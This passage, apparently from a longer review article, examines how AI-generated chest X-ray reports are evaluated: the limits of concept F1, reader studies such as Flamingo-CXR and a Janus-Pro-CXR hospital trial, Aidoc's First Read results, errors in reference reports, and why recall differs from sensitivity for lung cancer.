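Even a test set with many cancers wouldn't show whether a score gives missed cancers enough weight if radiologists only counted errors. A count of significant errors, like concept F1, treats a missed cancer and a missed effusion as one error each. RadMatch grades findings by urgency, but a nodule that needs follow-up would probably fall in the third of its four tiers, along with a small gallbladder polyp.

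A more direct test would be fairly easy to run. Xu and colleagues evaluated text search on a collection of reports with one labelled finding each, in eight categories of about 200 reports, including "lung nodule or mass" and enlarged heart. Researchers could delete the mention of the nodule from one group and of the enlarged heart from another, then compare how far each score falls. If the extractor recognised the wording, concept F1 would drop from 1 to 0 in both groups. CRIMSON and GREEN might drop further for the nodule, but no test so far has measured that.

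## What radiologists find when they read the reports

Automatic scores are a substitute for having radiologists read the reports, which is slow and expensive. Clinicians assessed the generated reports in only 4 of the 14 studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed. The few reader studies cover many errors that concept F1 leaves out, but most of them provide little evidence about cancer because they don't count missed nodules separately. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* recommends measuring diagnostic performance for individual findings as well as for whole reports.

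### Errors in generated and original reports

Google researchers built the report generator Flamingo-CXR in 2023. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023) had 16 radiologists in India assess its reports on 554 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and from Indian hospitals. Two radiologists assessed each case. In one task, they chose between the generated report and the original without knowing which was which. In another, they corrected a single report, either generated or original, gave a reason for each correction and marked whether the error was clinically significant. None of them had written the original reports.

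According to Tran and colleagues, the generated reports contained an average of 0.29 clinically significant errors each, and the radiologists' originals contained 0.10, or about one error for every ten reports. About 85% of the X-rays were abnormal, so both rates are probably higher than in ordinary practice. Flamingo-CXR is too old for us to infer much about current systems from its error rate, but the radiologists' rate is not outdated in the same way.

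The readers most often objected to the location or the finding itself in generated reports, and to the severity or the finding in the originals. An error in "finding" can be either a missed nodule or an invented effusion. Tu and colleagues' test of Med-PaLM M, another Google system from 2023, is more informative about this difference. Tran and colleagues cite 0.12 to 0.13 omissions per report, separately from 0.25 to 0.29 clinical errors, but don't say what the reports omitted.

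Tanno and colleagues' best-known result is easy to misread. In over 60% of cases, at least one of the two radiologists rated the generated report as good as the original or better. If each radiologist had made that choice independently in 37% of cases, at least one of the two would have made it in 60%:

1 − (1 − 0.37)² ≈ 0.60

Without assuming independence, the average radiologist's rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Tran and colleagues report that the two radiologists agreed on only 11–12% of abnormal cases. This figure probably counts only one kind of agreement, such as both favouring the generated report, because picking at random among "generated", "original" and "equal" would give the same answer in 33% of cases. The figures also changed in the published version, *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, which *ChestX-Transcribe*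 cites as finding the generated report preferable or equivalent in 56.1% of intensive-care cases and 77.7% of others.

### Janus-Pro-CXR in three hospitals

Janus-Pro-CXR is much newer and smaller, with 1 billion parameters, and takes one to two seconds per image on a laptop. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a micro-averaged F1 of 0.599 and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.423 over 14 concepts on MIMIC-CXR. Both are close to ARIVE's scores.

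They also publish a five-concept score for X-rays from 27 Chinese hospitals, but its concepts differ from those in the Boston score because they chose the five most common in each collection. The Chinese score includes lung lesions, so unlike the Boston score, it covers possible cancers.

Five radiologists with 8 to 15 years of experience then compared generated and original reports on 300 of the Chinese X-rays, without knowing which was which. They rated the quality of Janus-Pro-CXR's reports at 3.22 out of 5 on average, against 1.70 for ChatGPT 4o. Three or more of the five preferred Janus-Pro-CXR's report to the original in only 15.3% of cases, even though the model has one of the higher published concept scores. That score was measured on a different collection of X-rays, MIMIC-CXR.

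The main part of the study was a trial with 296 patients at three hospitals. Bai and colleagues randomly divided 20 junior radiologists into two groups. For each patient, a radiologist from one group edited a draft by Janus-Pro-CXR, and one from the other group wrote a report without the draft. A senior radiologist revised the reports before the hospital released them.

| | Without a draft | With a draft |
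|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Agreement score | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Time per report | 147.6 s | 120.6 s |
| Pneumonia diagnosed | 36.1% | 52.4% |

The agreement score comes from RADPEER, a system in which one radiologist rates how far another's report differs from their own view and whether the difference matters clinically.

Drafts clearly save time, but the evidence that they improve reports is mixed. The average scores rose slightly, and the quality scores varied less, which may mean fewer very poor reports. But three or more of the five evaluators preferred the report written with a draft in only 54.3% of cases. With 296 patients, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 60%, which includes the 50% expected by chance if evaluators had to choose one of the two reports, as in the test on 300 X-rays.

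The pneumonia figures are harder to interpret. Radiologists with a draft diagnosed pneumonia in about 48 more of the same 296 patients than those without one. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn "possible" findings into definite ones. Some of the extra diagnoses may have been correct and others false alarms, and average quality scores can't show which were which.

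Bai and colleagues write that better reports can directly reduce missed diagnoses, but the trial's main outcomes were quality, agreement, preference and time. Although patients with suspected lung cancer could take part, none of these outcomes measured whether the drafts helped radiologists find a tumour. Bai and colleagues conclude that the system can only assist radiologists for now.

### How dangerous is a report?

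Mondal, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *TransXplainRRG*, asked a radiologist to judge reports by the risk to the patient. Their generator reads the patient's clinical history along with the X-ray. An error that could cause harm at once, such as a missed pneumothorax, counts as an immediate risk. A missed incidental finding that could matter later, such as an enlarged heart, counts as a long-term risk. The published categories overlap, but subtracting the reports with both risks gives these counts for 100 generated reports:

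| Risk | All errors | Ignoring support devices |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate only | 31 | 20 |
| Long-term only | 18 | 14 |
| Both | 17 | 16 |
| None | 34 | 50 |

Two in three reports put the patient at some risk, and half still did when the radiologist ignored errors about tubes, catheters and pacemakers. The generator's micro-averaged F1 over 14 concepts was 0.559 on the full test set of 398 studies, which is not unusually low.

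A second radiologist rated the same reports and chose the same category in 55 of 100 cases. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p with the agreement e expected by chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

The published kappa is 0.303, which implies that the two radiologists would have agreed about 35% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.446, though it isn't obvious how to order categories such as "immediate" and "long-term". The RadMatch readers also often disagreed about which errors were significant. Another radiologist could therefore judge quite a different share of the reports to be risky.

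Mondal and colleagues describe omissions and invented findings separately but don't count either. The omissions include masses and nodules, but the 35 reports with a long-term risk can't be used to estimate missed cancers, because they would presumably include missed enlarged hearts as well as missed nodules. Only five of the 100 X-rays were normal, and the generator described all five correctly. Mondal and colleagues take this as evidence that it avoids false negatives, but a normal X-ray has no findings to miss.

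They also had language models shorten the generated reports to the abnormal findings. Both radiologists rated all the shortened reports in their comparison as safe. Since many of the original drafts carried risks, this presumably means only that shortening them did no further harm. But rewriting can introduce errors. When GPT-4 Turbo put a report's sentences in anatomical order in another task, it replaced unchanged pulmonary oedema with "No pulmonary edema".

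### The First Read study

Aidoc's First Read system drafts radiology reports. In June, Aidoc (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted it Breakthrough Device Designation for chest X-rays. The designation is meant to speed up development and review but isn't an approval. In late November, the company released preliminary results from more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, reported in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Independent specialists reviewed radiologists' reports without knowing which radiologists had used First Read.

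| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to be clinically important | 4.4% | 2.4% |

Aidoc describes the result for chest X-rays as a 31% reduction in important discrepancies, which is 15 fewer per 1,000 reports. This is the company's own evidence about its product, and the difference is an effect of First Read only if the two groups of cases and radiologists were otherwise alike. The headline figures also combine every kind of discrepancy, so they don't show whether radiologists missed fewer nodules.

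Like the trial of Janus-Pro-CXR, this study measured radiologists' finished reports, while concept F1 usually measures unedited drafts. An omission in a draft does no harm if the radiologist notices it, but a radiologist who trusts the draft may look less carefully for what it leaves out. Tran and colleagues list such automation bias among the risks of AI-written text. To measure it, researchers would have to compare how often radiologists report a nodule after reading a draft that omits it and after reading no draft.

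### Errors and gaps in the reference reports

The same studies also found flaws in the reference reports. Aidoc's reviewers found an important discrepancy in 4.8% of chest X-ray reports that radiologists wrote without First Read, and Tanno and colleagues' readers found a significant error in roughly one original report in ten. In the test of CXR-LLaVA, radiologists accepted only 84.0% of the reference reports. The studies covered different kinds of patients and defined errors differently. Their rates also depend on a second radiologist's opinion, which may be wrong too.

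Radiologists deliberately leave some findings out of the reference reports. In one of Mondal and colleagues' examples, the doctor wanted to know whether a newly inserted catheter was in the right place. The radiologist compared the X-ray with an earlier one, described the catheter and wrote that the image was otherwise unchanged. The generated report missed the catheter but described a pacemaker that was visible on the X-ray and that the radiologist had not mentioned.

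Concept F1 handles this case badly whichever list it uses. The 14-concept list counts both a catheter and a pacemaker as "support devices", so the two reports match and the missed catheter does not lower the score. A finer list would rightly count the catheter as a false negative, but it would also wrongly count the pacemaker as a false positive. The phrase "otherwise unchanged" could hide a known nodule in the same way.

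Generators often don't have the earlier images that such reports rely on. Mondal and colleagues ran MAIRA-2 without earlier studies and got a micro-averaged F1 of 0.368 on their MIMIC-CXR test set, while its developers had reported 0.581 on a larger test set. Mondal and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing studies, but that is probably only part of the reason. MAIRA-2 also scored 0.375 instead of the published 0.525 on the Indiana University X-rays, which include only one examination per patient, so there were no earlier studies to leave out.

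Bai and colleagues avoided this problem in their trial by enrolling only patients who had no earlier chest X-ray to compare against. That makes the comparison with radiologists fairer, but it excludes patients whose known nodule has grown. In a separate test on 50 patients, the average quality score of the generated reports was 3.23 with the frontal image alone and 3.42 with a side view as well.

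### Recall against a report is not sensitivity for cancer

Radiologists miss some lung cancers on chest X-rays. Sensitivity for cancer is the share of all patients with cancer whose tumour a system reports. Recall against reference reports covers only the tumours that a radiologist reported. Write d for the share of cancers that radiologists reported, r for the generator's recall on those and m for the share of the remaining cancers that it finds:

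Sensitivity = d × r + (1 − d) × m

Suppose radiologists reported 80 of 100 cancers and the generator mentions half of those 80. Its recall is 50%, but its sensitivity could be anywhere from 40%, if it mentions none of the other 20 cancers, to 60%, if it mentions them all. The lower half of that range is more likely, because tumours that radiologists missed tend to be harder to see and the generator was trained on radiologists' reports.

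Published recall also differs from sensitivity for cancer because most reported lesions aren't cancers. Park and colleagues' system found about 50 of the 270 lung lesions in its test set, a recall of 19%. If 27 of the 270 were cancers, the system could have found all of them or none. A generator that detects large masses but misses small scars might do much better on cancers than its recall suggests. One that misses small early tumours could do worse on the cancers for which early detection matters most.

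Errors in the reference reports can also cause generators to be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays have a nodule. The radiologists report 80 of these and also report nodules on 10 X-rays that have none, so 90 reference reports affirm a nodule. Assume the extractor makes no mistakes.

| Generator | Real nodules found | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every radiologist's decision | 80 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
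| Cautious: finds 72 of the reported real nodules and no others | 72 | 72 | 0 | 18 | 0.889 |
| Always right | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 0.842 |
| Finds the same 72 and 16 that radiologists missed | 88 | 72 | 16 | 18 | 0.809 |

The generator that is always right scores lower than the cautious one, which misses 28 real nodules. The always-correct generator is marked down for 20 false positives, which are real nodules that the radiologists missed, and 10 false negatives, which are nodules that they reported but that don't exist. A generator that makes the same errors as the radiologists gets a perfect score. The last generator finds everything that the cautious one finds and 16 more real nodules, but those extra findings lower its score from 0.889 to 0.809.

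These errors in the reference reports matter less while generators still miss most of the nodules that radiologists report. A recall of 19% is poor even if one reference report in ten is wrong. The errors will matter more as generators approach radiologists' performance, because a high score will then depend partly on repeating the radiologists' mistakes.

### Panels, CT and tissue samples

Having several radiologists label each X-ray directly can reduce the effect of one reader's mistakes. Tanno and colleagues did this for their Indian test set, taking the majority vote of five readings per X-ray from a pool of 18 US radiologists. Judged by these labels, Flamingo-CXR's reports were about as accurate overall as one of two other radiologists. But the labels covered only six conditions, which included enlarged heart, pleural effusion and fracture but not lung lesions. A majority vote also misses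 any tumour that most of the panel overlooks, and the image model that RadRef uses in place of a reference report may miss it too.

CT gives a more independent standard for nodules, and Khovanova and colleagues used it in their test of CXR-LLaVA. But CT also reveals nodules too small or faint for anyone to see on an X-ray. A fair test would therefore give radiologists the same X-rays, without the CT scans, and compare their detection rate with the generator's. It would also need CT scans taken within a few weeks of the X-rays, because nodules can appear or grow over a longer gap.

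A CT scan usually can't prove that a nodule is cancer. That takes a tissue sample, and doctors take samples only from patients they already suspect have cancer. If a test set contains only cancers that someone spotted on the X-ray, both radiologists and report generators will seem better than they are. Researchers can correct for this by starting with patients who had confirmed lung cancer and going back to their earlier X-rays, including those that radiologists had reported as normal.

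AlArab, Bukhari and colleagues tested an AI detection program on missed lung cancers and presented the study at a US conference in April 2026 (Imaging Technology News, 2026). If researchers scored a report generator on such cases against the original reports, every tumour it correctly reported would count as a false positive, because the original reports don't mention it. The test also needs X-rays from people who stayed cancer-free, or a program that flags every image would get a perfect score.

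The existing concept lists would still be useful with confirmed cases. An extractor could check whether each generated report mentions a nodule or mass, and a radiologist with the CT scan could check whether the report puts it in the right place. If the generator found half of 200 confirmed cancers, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 43% to 57%, which is narrow enough to distinguish it from a generator that found a third. Most hospitals would need years to collect that many X-rays with a visible tumour, and the set would test only one disease. Many of the other findings on a concept list can't be confirmed with a tissue sample and seldom have a CT scan from the same week, so researchers will probably keep using radiologists' readings as the standard.
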